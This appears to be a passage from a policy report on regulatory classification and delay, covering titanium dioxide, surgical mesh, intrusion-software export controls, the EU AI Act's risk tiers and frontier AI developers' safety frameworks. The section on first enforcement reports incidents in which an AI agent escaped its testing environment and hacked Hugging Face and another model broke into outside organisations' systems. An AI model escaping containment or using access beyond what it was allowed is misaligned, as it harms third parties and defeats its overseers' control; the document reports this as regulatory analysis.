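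### Speed and delay

One argument for voluntary programmes is that binding rules are usually slow. The PFOA companies finished their phase-out five years before EPA's rule, and 33/50 reached its goal while EPA was still writing the air standards. EPA learned about 123 materials through the nanomaterials programme in under a year, and a binding rule would have taken far longer. Cooperation can also bring in experts and data that an agency couldn't easily demand. However, EPA did little to publicise the companies that helped with the children's programme, which would not have encouraged others to take part.

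Critics answer that the law is slow partly because officials try the voluntary route first. GAO warned in 2010 that nanomaterials might be reaching the market without review while EPA prepared its rules. The Royal Society had supported Britain's scheme only if it did not delay research into the risks. Other governments chose mandatory reporting after watching the British and American schemes, according to EDF's *Nano reporting goes mandatory* (2009).

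The nine-year wait in the United States can't be blamed entirely on the voluntary programme. EPA had restricted or banned only five existing chemicals since 1976, so it might have been just as slow without one. But a voluntary programme gives an agency a respectable reason to wait. EPA's advisers had listed the participation rate as a test of the nanomaterials programme's success, without saying what rate would count as failure. A minimum rate and a deadline set in advance could have let EPA treat the turnout of 29 submitters as grounds to start work on a binding rule in 2009.

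## Case histories of three disputed classifications

A case history can explain why a particular decision took ten years, which statistical comparisons can't, because it follows one product through the documents and sets out the reasons that officials, manufacturers and judges gave at each step. But one case can't show how often the same thing happens elsewhere.

Titanium dioxide, surgical mesh and intrusion software are all unusual cases. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell knew of no earlier EU-wide hazard classification that a court had overturned (*European General Court Annuls Harmonized Classification and Labeling of Titanium Dioxide*, 2022). Mesh accounts for one of only six decisions since 2013 in which the FDA moved a device type to a higher class. The United States normally adopts changes to the Wassenaar lists within a few months (Steptoe, *Cybersecurity Community Beware*), but it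 took about eight years to adopt those on intrusion software. These three cases probably make reclassification look slower than it usually is, because long and bitter disputes leave the best records.

### Titanium dioxide: a dispute over evidence

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in products such as paint, plastic, paper and toothpaste. In May 2016 ANSES, the French agency that also runs the nanomaterials register, proposed that the EU classify it as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. ECHA's risk committee chose the lower category of "suspected" carcinogen in September 2017. The Commission consulted the public in early 2019, adopted the committee's classification that October and published it in February 2020, according to the General Court of the European Union's *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022).

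The classification covered powders containing at least 1% breathable particles, meaning those no more than 10 micrometres across. Suppliers had until 1 October 2021 to change their labels and safety data sheets, so no EU-wide cancer classification applied to the powder for more than five years after the French proposal.

The committee relied heavily on a 1995 experiment by Heinrich and colleagues, in which rats that inhaled titanium dioxide developed lung tumours. When an animal inhales more dust than its lungs can clear, the dust builds up, the lungs become inflamed and tumours can follow, even if the dust isn't very toxic in itself. Tumours in badly overloaded lungs are therefore weak evidence about titanium dioxide in particular, so the committee had to estimate how much dust had built up in the rats' lungs.

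It used a standard method, the Morrow calculation, which depends on the volume of the dust:

volume = mass ÷ density.

The committee used the density of single particles of titanium dioxide. But particles this small tend to stick together in clumps, which are less dense because they contain gaps. If single particles weighed 4 milligrams per cubic millimetre and clumps weighed 2, then 4 milligrams of dust would fill 1 cubic millimetre as single particles and 2 as clumps. By using the higher density, the committee could have underestimated the volume of dust and judged an overloaded lung acceptable.

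Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment took the Commission to court. Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Sweden supported the Commission. In November 2022 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, annulled the classification. The judges held that the conclusion about the rats' lungs was implausible because the committee had ignored the clumping (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019*, 2022).

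The General Court gave a second reason. EU law allows officials to classify a substance as a carcinogen only if it has the "intrinsic property" of causing cancer, which the judges took to mean a property the substance has "in and of itself". Titanium dioxide seemed to cause tumours only as fine dust in amounts that overwhelmed the lungs. The committee itself had called this toxicity "non-intrinsic in a classical sense".

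This second argument matters beyond one pigment because it concerns the line between hazard and risk. Classification is supposed to cover only hazard, and how much people inhale is normally a question of risk. On that view, the court was wrong to count the quantity of dust against the classification. But if almost any fine dust that doesn't dissolve would cause the same tumours, the hazard seems to come from the size of the particles, and it is odd to label one substance for it.

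France and the Commission appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's higher court, in February 2023. Such appeals don't normally suspend a judgment, but this one did, according to the French government's statement in the National Law Review's *France Appeals European General Court Decision Annulling the Harmonized Classification and Labeling* (2023). Companies therefore had to keep labelling the powder as a suspected carcinogen, even though a court had already found the classification unlawful.

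In February 2025 Advocate General Ćapeta, whose advice doesn't bind the Court of Justice, recommended sending the case back to the General Court. She argued that when the science is uncertain, the law leaves the choice between interpretations to the Commission, and that "courts are not scientists and cannot become scientists". In her reading, the committee knew about the clumping and chose the standard density anyway, and its poor explanation of that choice didn't prove that it had ignored the problem. She also wanted a broad meaning for "intrinsic properties" that would include hazards from a substance's form or physical state (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025, *EU Advocate General Recommends Overturning Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling*).

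Kila (2025), in *Titanium Dioxide*, objects that the Advocate General would have let judges overturn the choice of density only if it was "scientifically impossible", which a company could almost never prove. Kila's law firm advises industry, but the objection is fair, because judges who accept any choice that isn't impossible would provide very little check on officials.

On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals. It agreed with the Advocate General that the General Court had gone too far by deciding for itself which density was right. But it upheld the annulment because nothing in the committee's opinion showed that the committee had considered the clumping when it chose a density. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025) adds that the court had no need to rule on "intrinsic properties", since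 the annulment could stand without that argument. Officials who want to classify another fine dust still don't know which meaning of that term applies.

If the committee had included a few paragraphs of reasoning about clumping, the classification might have survived. But considering the clumping might also have led the committee to a different answer, since a lower density would have made the key experiment look less reliable. In *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, the consumer group foodwatch calls the judgment contradictory and fears that it will encourage more lawsuits from industry. The court's distinction is a fine one, because judges can't fault a committee for overlooking the clumping unless they have first decided that clumping matters. That is itself a scientific judgment, though not a very hard one in this case.

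ECHA removed the classification from its website on 25 August 2025. The producers' association TDMA, in *The European Chemicals Agency removes the harmonised classification of titanium dioxide* (2025), interprets the annulment as retroactive, which would mean the labels were never legally required. In practice, companies had to use them for three years and ten months.

The courts did not find that the powder is safe to inhale. BfR's *ECJ upholds overturning of titanium dioxide's classification* (2025) calls the research on whether it causes cancer inconclusive. Expert workshops have concluded that rats' lungs react more strongly to this kind of dust than human lungs do, but scientists still disagree about what the rats' tumours mean for people. The producers are paying for a large study in collaboration with ANSES, the agency that proposed the classification.

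The EU has banned titanium dioxide as a food additive since August 2022. EFSA could not rule out that eating it damages genetic material, and under food law that doubt was enough for a ban. Officials had to justify classifying the inhaled powder, however, so doubt about their evidence favoured the manufacturers. The pigment is still legal in medicines and in sunscreens, except sprays that could reach the lungs.

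### Surgical mesh: harm that appeared after sale

Pelvic organ prolapse happens when the tissues that hold up the bladder, womb or bowel weaken, often after childbirth, and an organ bulges into the vagina. Surgeons can repair it with the patient's own tissue, or reinforce the repair with mesh, a screen, usually plastic, that stays in the body permanently.

Surgeons began using mesh to repair hernias in the 1950s. In the 1970s gynaecologists began to insert hernia mesh through the abdomen to repair prolapse, and in the 1990s they began to insert it through the vagina, cutting it to shape themselves. The FDA put surgical mesh in Class II in 1988. From 1992 it cleared mesh for prolapse repair under that general classification, and in 2002 it cleared the first product designed specifically for that purpose. Kits with insertion tools followed.

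The FDA cleared more than 100 submissions for prolapse mesh. Makers usually supported them with laboratory or animal tests and no clinical data, according to FDA's *Urogynecologic Surgical Mesh* (2011). A chain of 510(k) comparisons extended mesh from hernia repair to prolapse repair, a very different operation, without a separate decision about whether the new use belonged in the same class.

In October 2008 the FDA warned doctors about complications, which it described as rare. Between 2008 and 2010 it received 1,503 reports of injuries, deaths and malfunctions connected with prolapse mesh, more than five times as many as in the previous three years. Seven of the reports were of deaths. The FDA attributed three to the operation to place the mesh (two perforated bowels and a haemorrhage) and four to later medical complications not directly related to the operation.

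The FDA acknowledged that the rise in reports could reflect more operations, more products or more awareness after its own warning. The published studies were better evidence. Across 110 studies of 11,785 women, mesh inserted through the vagina wore through the vaginal wall within a year in about 10% of patients. More than half of the women whose permanent plastic mesh wore through needed surgery to remove the exposed mesh, and some needed two or three more operations. For mesh inserted through the abdomen, the typical rate was 4% within 23 months. Researchers had not shown that vaginal mesh left patients better off than a repair without mesh.

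The FDA's figures also show how much injury reports can miss. American surgeons did about 300,000 prolapse operations in 2010. About a third used mesh, and surgeons inserted it through the vagina in three quarters of those, or about 75,000 operations. At a rate of 10%, about 7,500 women would have had exposed mesh from that year's operations alone, five times the number of reports of every kind that the FDA received in three years.

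In July 2011 the FDA stopped describing the complications of vaginal mesh for prolapse as rare. That September an expert panel agreed that the mesh belonged in Class III. In January 2012 the FDA began ordering manufacturers to study their products after sale, and within about a year it had sent 95 such orders to 34 companies. It proposed the move to Class III in April 2014 and completed it on 5 January 2016.

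Some people wanted the FDA to go further. The campaign group Public Citizen petitioned for a ban in 2011, and the agency refused in 2014 (Public Citizen, *Banning sales of surgical mesh*). Eight of the 26 comments on one of the proposed orders asked for a ban, a recall or a suspension of all surgical mesh. The FDA replied that a ban requires a finding of unreasonable and substantial risk, and that a mandatory recall requires a reasonable probability of serious harm. It thought the evidence met neither standard, and that mesh might still help some women with severe or recurrent prolapse.

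To move the mesh to Class III, its highest-risk class, the FDA only had to find that the Class II controls weren't enough. The makers then had to prove that their products were safe and effective, but the law gave them 30 months from the reclassification to apply for approval. Two commenters asked the FDA to require applications immediately, and the agency answered that it had no power to do so. The products therefore stayed on sale until at least July 2018.

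As that deadline passed, the FDA ordered the last company selling mesh for prolapse of the rectum to stop. Boston Scientific and Coloplast had applied for approval of three other products. In February 2019 a panel advised that mesh should have to work better after three years than a repair without it, and be about as safe. The companies' data did not meet this standard, and on 16 April 2019 the FDA ordered them to stop selling at once. No mesh for vaginal prolapse repair has FDA approval, according to the FDA's *Urogynecologic Surgical Mesh Implants*. Mesh inserted through the abdomen stayed in Class II, as did the mesh slings used for urinary incontinence.

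The final results of the studies the FDA had ordered came out in 2021 and 2022. After three years, the Boston Scientific and Coloplast products were about as effective and safe as repairs without mesh. The FDA did not change its position. It still considers mesh to carry an additional risk of wearing through the vaginal wall, and there is little reason to accept that risk without a greater benefit.

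The results give reasonable grounds both to criticize the agency for removing three products that did no worse than the alternative and to credit it with sparing women a permanent implant that did no better. Under the Class II rules, similar results might well have kept the products on sale, so the outcome depended at least as much on who had to prove what as on what the studies found.

### Intrusion software: a dispute over definition

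Intrusion software, broadly, is software for getting into other people's computers or phones without being noticed. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, concerned about surveillance and espionage, added entries to their dual-use list for the systems used to deliver and control such software and the know-how for developing it.

But people who defend computers need much of the same know-how. When researchers find a security flaw, they explain it to the software's maker, often in another country, so that the maker can fix it. After an attack, companies and governments share what they have learned about the attacker's methods. A definition based on what the tools can do will cover these people as well as the companies that sell spying tools.

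The US Commerce Department published a draft rule on 20 May 2015 and received almost 300 comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) groups the objections into three: that the entries covered more than officials intended and inaccurately described what they meant to control, that exporters would need licences for much legitimate business, and that the control on know-how could cripple security research. Members of Congress also objected, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*.

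The department decided that the problem lay in the international text, so it went back to Wassenaar instead of softening its own draft. The members negotiated through 2016 and 2017 and published narrower entries in December 2017. These exempt know-how exchanged to report security flaws or respond to attacks, and software that only provides basic updates. They also describe the controlled systems more precisely, to separate malicious tools from ordinary ones. The definition of intrusion software stayed in place, so the members settled the dispute mainly by adding exceptions.

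The Commerce Department adopted the new text in October 2021, effective 19 January 2022. It also created an exception that lets companies send the controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence. Stricter conditions apply to government buyers in certain countries, including China and Russia, and to some private buyers. Exporters cannot use the exception if they have reason to know that the buyer will use the item to break into systems without permission. After eight years of dispute over how to define the product, the American rule therefore depends largely on who is buying it and why.

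The department expected the effect to be small. In 2020, companies had made 980 shipments, worth $39 million, under the existing list entries that the rule touched, and only 120 of those shipments would have needed a licence application under the new rule. But DLA Piper's *BIS interim final rule* (2021) warns that the exception depends so much on the facts of each sale that it will help in only a narrow set of cases. Both can be true, because a company may have to study the rule closely even when it turns out not to need a licence.

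### Where the time went

| | Titanium dioxide | Surgical mesh | Intrusion software (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official step | French proposal, May 2016 | Warning to doctors, October 2008 | Wassenaar listing, 2013 |
| Stricter rule took effect | October 2021 | January 2016, with 30 months to apply for approval | January 2022 (announced date) |
| Time to that point | 5 years 5 months | 7 years 3 months | About 8 years |
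| Final outcome | Classification annulled, August 2025 | Off the market, April 2019 | Narrower control in force |
| Total time | 9 years 3 months | 10 years 6 months | About 8 years |
| Protection in the meantime | None EU-wide, then labels for almost 4 years | Warnings, then compulsory studies | Older controls on some items |

These starting points aren't equivalent. Vaginal mesh had been on the market for years before the FDA's first warning, so women were exposed to it for much longer than ten and a half years. The French proposal, by contrast, was already a formal request to change the law.

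Disagreement between experts explains only part of the delay. ECHA's committee reached its opinion on titanium dioxide by consensus in 16 months, but the labels took another four years. The FDA's panel agreed in 2011 that vaginal mesh belonged in Class III, seven and a half years before the last products left the market. The Wassenaar members settled the text on intrusion software in December 2017, and the United States took nearly four more years to adopt it. Drafting, consultation, transition periods and lawsuits accounted for most of the remaining delay.

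In each case, the rules in force during the dispute were those that had applied before it or those left in place by the latest official decision. No official chose them by asking which mistake would be worse. In the two-error formula, that question matters most where one of the mistakes is hard to undo. A company can take a warning off a bag of pigment, but implanted mesh can't always be removed, and removal doesn't always end the pain. Yet the pigment carried a label for most of the lawsuit, while surgeons could go on implanting mesh for seven and a half years after the panel's advice.

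The FDA used the waiting time better than it had with the old Class III devices, whose makers it had not required to run trials. In 2012 it ordered studies to provide evidence for its final decision, and it let makers use the data in their applications for approval. But the studies did not limit how many women received mesh in the meantime, and their final results appeared only after the products had left the market.

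Waiting may have been the safer choice for intrusion software. Under the 2015 draft, researchers might have needed licences to warn software makers about flaws, and attackers could have kept using those flaws in the meantime. But the wait also let American companies sell some surveillance tools abroad without a licence for six years longer than the draft would have allowed. Items already covered by older controls, such as those on encryption and secret listening devices, still needed whatever licence those controls required. Nobody has published a count of the sales the draft would have stopped.

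## AI systems under the EU's risk tiers

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and amended it two years later, before the duties for high-risk systems had begun. No AI system has yet been through a ten-year dispute like the one over vaginal mesh, so the evidence is mostly the rules and the early conduct of companies and officials. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The text now in force is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

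The Act sorts AI systems, meaning finished products and services, into tiers mainly by their purpose. It sorts general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, into separate tiers mainly by the amount of computing used to train them. Both sets of tiers can apply to one product. For example, a recruitment tool built on a language model could be a high-risk system, while the model inside it has its own tier and a different company is responsible for it.

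| Tier for AI systems | Examples | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring | Nobody may sell or use them | February 2025 for the original list |
| High-risk | Software that screens job applicants, AI that controls a lift's brakes | Risk management, good data, documentation, testing, human oversight | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfake generators | Tell people that AI is involved | August 2026 |
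| Everything else | Spam filters | Almost none | |

A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already requires an outside body to check. Alternatively, its use may be listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as education, employment, policing and migration.

### How a system changes tier

A provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, can decide for itself that a listed use is not high-risk. The system must pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. It must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for an assessment that someone else will make. Software that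 puts CVs into a standard format would probably qualify, but software that scores applicants from their personal data would not, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

No official approves a provider's decision that its AI system is exempt from the high-risk rules. The provider writes down its reasoning, registers the system in an EU database before selling it, and hands over the reasoning if a national authority asks. Exporters classify their own products in much the same way, but an exporter in doubt can ask for a ruling. An AI provider saves a lot of work by concluding that its system is exempt, and its customers have little reason to object. Authorities can use the database to find decisions to check, and they can order a provider that got it wrong to comply. The Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement. The EU's data protection authorities advised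 against this, and legislators kept the requirement but shortened the form.

A system can also change tier when a person or company puts it to a new use, and whoever does so becomes the responsible provider. An employer becomes the provider, for example, if it sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants. If the chatbot's developer has ruled out high-risk uses, as it presumably could in its terms of use, it owes the employer no help, and the employer would have to document a system that it did not build and can't inspect.

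Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. Changes that the original provider planned and documented in its first assessment don't count as substantial, even if the system keeps learning after sale. This rule resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans, except that for most listed uses the provider does the assessment itself, so no outsider has approved the plan.

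Whether AI inside a product is high-risk depends largely on whether it counts as a "safety component". According to the recitals of the European Union's amending law, the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk. Under the new one, a component counts if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger people, whatever the provider intended. Software that shortens the wait for a lift therefore stays out of the high-risk tier unless a fault in it could hurt somebody. The failure test makes some disputes easier to settle, because engineers can investigate how software fails, whereas the main evidence of a provider's intentions is what it wrote down.

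The Commission can add, change or remove uses in Annex III without a new law. A new use must pose at least as much risk as those already listed, and the Commission has to consider how widely people use the system, whether it has already caused harm, whether people can opt out and how easily anyone can reverse the result. A use could therefore move into the high-risk tier simply because it became popular. But the Commission can only add uses in areas that the list already covers, so only legislators can add a dangerous use in a new area. To remove a use, the Commission must find that it no longer poses significant risks and that removal would not reduce the overall level of protection. Read strictly, the second condition is hard to meet unless another law guards against the same harm.

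Legislators have already moved one kind of system to the top tier. The 2026 amendments prohibit AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this, as well as ordinary image generators if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. An image generator's tier thus depends partly on its provider's conduct, which is unusual. When the FDA moved tanning lamps to a higher class, the change applied to all manufacturers' lamps, including those of careful manufacturers. Safeguards that were adequate at launch may become inadequate once users find a way around them, because the provider has to correct misuse that it observes or that people report.

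### Systems that are hard to place

In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 business AI systems under the draft Act. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%. The high-risk share of the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, whereas the Commission had expected 5–15% of all AI systems to be high-risk. The sample was not random, so the shares don't carry over to the whole market. The exception for low-risk versions of listed uses came after the study. It would settle some of the doubtful cases but create others, since people can disagree about whether software "materially" influences a decision.

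Most of that uncertainty concerned definitions, which official guidelines might clarify but further tests of the systems would not. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with a comprehensive list of examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May, three and a half months late. The consultation was due to close on 23 June, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

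The draft guidelines cover both reasons why a system can be high-risk and give practical examples. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* lists the other topics, which include a system's intended purpose, human involvement, the exception for listed uses, and complex or "agentic" systems, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. A general-purpose agent is hard to classify in a regime that sorts systems by purpose, because its user decides what it does.

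Under the drafts, providers should use only the AI Act's definition of a safety component, not those in other product laws, according to Mondaq. Legislators rewrote the Act's definition two months later, so some of the drafts' reasoning may be out of date.

Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the drafts cover only whether a system is high-risk, and that compliance guidance will follow. Even the final guidelines won't bind anyone until the Court of Justice confirms their reading, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. The court has left the meaning of a substance's "intrinsic properties" open since the titanium dioxide case, so a company that follows the guidelines could wait a long time to find out whether it was right.

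### The postponement

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them. Negotiators expected to agree in late April, but they disagreed about which product laws the Act should cover, as Mondaq reported. The amendments took effect six days before the first deadline and moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. They also removed machinery from the Act's direct requirements, and the Commission must write equivalent ones into machinery law by August 2028.

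According to the amending law's recitals, the rules were delayed because technical standards, guidance and the national enforcement authorities were all behind schedule. Companies would have had to comply without knowing how, at a much higher cost. These are good reasons, although the Commission was responsible for some of the missing guidance.

In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about postponing the core rules while AI was changing quickly, and asked legislators to keep the original dates for some duties. Digital rights groups criticized the wider package as a rollback of people's rights.

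The exemption for legacy products makes the effects of the delay last longer than sixteen months. One lawful sale before the deadline exempts every later copy of the same design, so the delay adds another sixteen months' worth of products to the exempt group. A company that sells one copy of a hiring system on 1 December 2027 could still be selling it to private employers in 2035. Providers also have a reason to launch early and then leave the design unchanged, as makers of medical software do under the EU's device rules. The incentive may be weaker for AI, since customers are likely to abandon a product that never improves.

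The timetable is still tight. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidance on AI in regulated products and until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring systems after sale, which is three months before the first duties begin. If the Commission is late again, companies will have the same argument for another postponement.

### The two tiers for models

Providers of any general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Models released under a free and open-source licence with published weights are exempt from most of the documentation duties, unless they fall in the stricter systemic-risk tier. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. They must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents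 and protect the models against theft and attack.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations in total. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will, which can happen before training ends. The provider may argue in the notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it must substantiate the claim, and the Commission decides.

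A model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations stays in the lighter tier unless the Commission designates it for the stricter one, so officials have to justify the change. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and it must consider criteria such as the model's size, abilities and number of users. Every chemical registered under REACH starts in the light tier, and every new type of medical device starts in the strict tier under American law, whereas an AI model's starting tier under the Act depends on the amount of computation used to train it.

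A provider whose model the Commission has designated can request a reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal, if it has new, objective and detailed reasons. That is quick compared with the 21 years between the first petition on bone growth stimulators and their move to a lower class. But the Act has no matching procedure for a model that entered the tier through the presumption and whose provider failed to rebut it. The compute used to train a model cannot be reduced afterwards, so such a model will stay above the threshold unless the Commission raises it, however ordinary the model becomes.

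A model can also pass the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after release, because the Act counts training cumulatively. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, releases it and then uses another 3 × 10²⁴ to improve it, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the developer has to notify. The rule is looser for other companies that modify the model. Commission guidelines from July 2025 generally treat such a company as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. Few companies will use that much, and a much smaller amount of training can remove a model's safeguards.

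### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties for models are broad, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes in detail how to meet them. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about two months after the legal deadline. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter covers only those with systemic risk.

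About 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, Kroet (2025) reported. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* later listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list either.

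A company that refuses to sign the code still has every duty in the Act. A signatory can point to the code to show that it complies, whereas other companies have to persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. However, signing doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, because only formal European standards can do that. Before the 2026 amendments, the Commission could have approved the code by a binding act, giving it general validity across the EU. Legislators removed that power as unnecessary, given the code's limited legal effect.

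This arrangement is much stronger than EPA's voluntary programme for nanomaterials, which most companies could ignore without consequence. It also fits Segerson and Miceli's threat model quite well, because the Commission could have imposed common rules if the code had not been ready by August 2025 or if officials had judged it inadequate. Companies had strong reason to accept a code they had helped to discuss. But the high turnout is weak evidence that the code makes models safer, since signatories were bound to do most of what it requires anyway, and nobody has yet compared their conduct with that of the companies that refused to sign.

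### The first enforcement

The duties for models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 were the first test of these powers. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations.

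OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models. The requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments that they can't break out of. Both companies had signed the code, but this did not stop the regulator from intervening once something had gone wrong.

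*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources, who said that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and both incidents happened during tests. But it also requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that may come from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. A court may eventually have to decide which provision prevails. If the exemption does, the strict tier will not cover a model that does damage before its release. If the duty to assess risks does, the tier will cover some of what happens inside a laboratory, which seems closer to what is needed to prevent such incidents.

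### Does 10²⁵ pick out the right models?

A compute threshold is easy to apply because officials can't see inside a model before its release, while a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts. But the threshold is a crude guide to danger, just as the export limits on computers and AI chips were.

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, many of them considerably fewer. The disclosure accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks.

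Anthropic's statement does not show that these models fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which is a tenth of Anthropic's figure. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be well under Anthropic's figure but five times the EU's threshold. Any excess over that threshold is smaller than many people thought, because outsiders had often overestimated how much computing Claude needed. If outside estimates can be that wrong, the Commission can't easily check from outside whether a company should have notified it.

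The EU's threshold is also likely to become less useful as developers need less computing to reach a given level of ability. Suppose that the computing needed halves every year. If a model takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 2026, an equally capable model in 2029 would take 5 × 10²⁴, half the threshold, and would fall in the lighter tier instead of the strict one. Faster chips pushed ordinary computers into the strict tier of American export controls, whereas better algorithms could let dangerous AI models out of the EU's strict tier.

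Anthropic's statement bears more directly on American state law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's law uses the same number, as did the abandoned federal licence rule for model weights. California requires developers to publish a safety report with each new model above the threshold, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models would apparently not need one. The company's largest models may well exceed the threshold, as a reply to the LessWrong post points out, and one such model is enough for the law to apply to a developer. Anthropic would then have to publish a general safety framework, but not reports for its models below the threshold, including those that advanced the frontier.

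Under the AI Act, a model with "high-impact capabilities" belongs in the systemic-risk tier however little computing was used to train it, and its provider must notify the Commission. In practice, a provider whose model falls below the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations has little reason to conclude that the model has such capabilities. The Commission must update the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary, but it was still 10²⁵ after the July 2026 amendments.

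Measuring what a model can do would be more direct, and AI developers' own safety levels already partly do this. But tests miss some capabilities too. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan answered that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could stay within such a limit and still make its model far more capable.

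## AI developers' own risk tiers

The EU sorts general-purpose models mainly by how much computing went into training them, while the companies that make the most advanced models sort them by what they can do, with more safeguards for more dangerous abilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that have published such a framework, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The frameworks began as voluntary codes, and each company writes its own tiers, runs most of the tests and decides which tier its product is in.

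### The thresholds

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use known kinds of weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the world-class specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. The other two concern AI systems that could sabotage organisations that rely on them, and systems that could automate or dramatically speed up research, especially AI research.

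At CB-1, Anthropic uses filters that block dangerous requests, exempts only users it trusts, pays outsiders to find ways around the filters, and protects the model's weights against theft. At CB-2, it promises to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses and to advise governments on detecting threats.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. The framework requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model, and during development for a Critical one. A High rating in biology is roughly equivalent to Anthropic's CB-1.

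Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. In April 2026 the company added a second kind of level, called "tracked", in some areas.

### Who tests and who decides

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, show how much these decisions depend on judgement. In one exercise, expert teams used the model to plan difficult biology projects. No plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the work, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, which had come out seven weeks earlier. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

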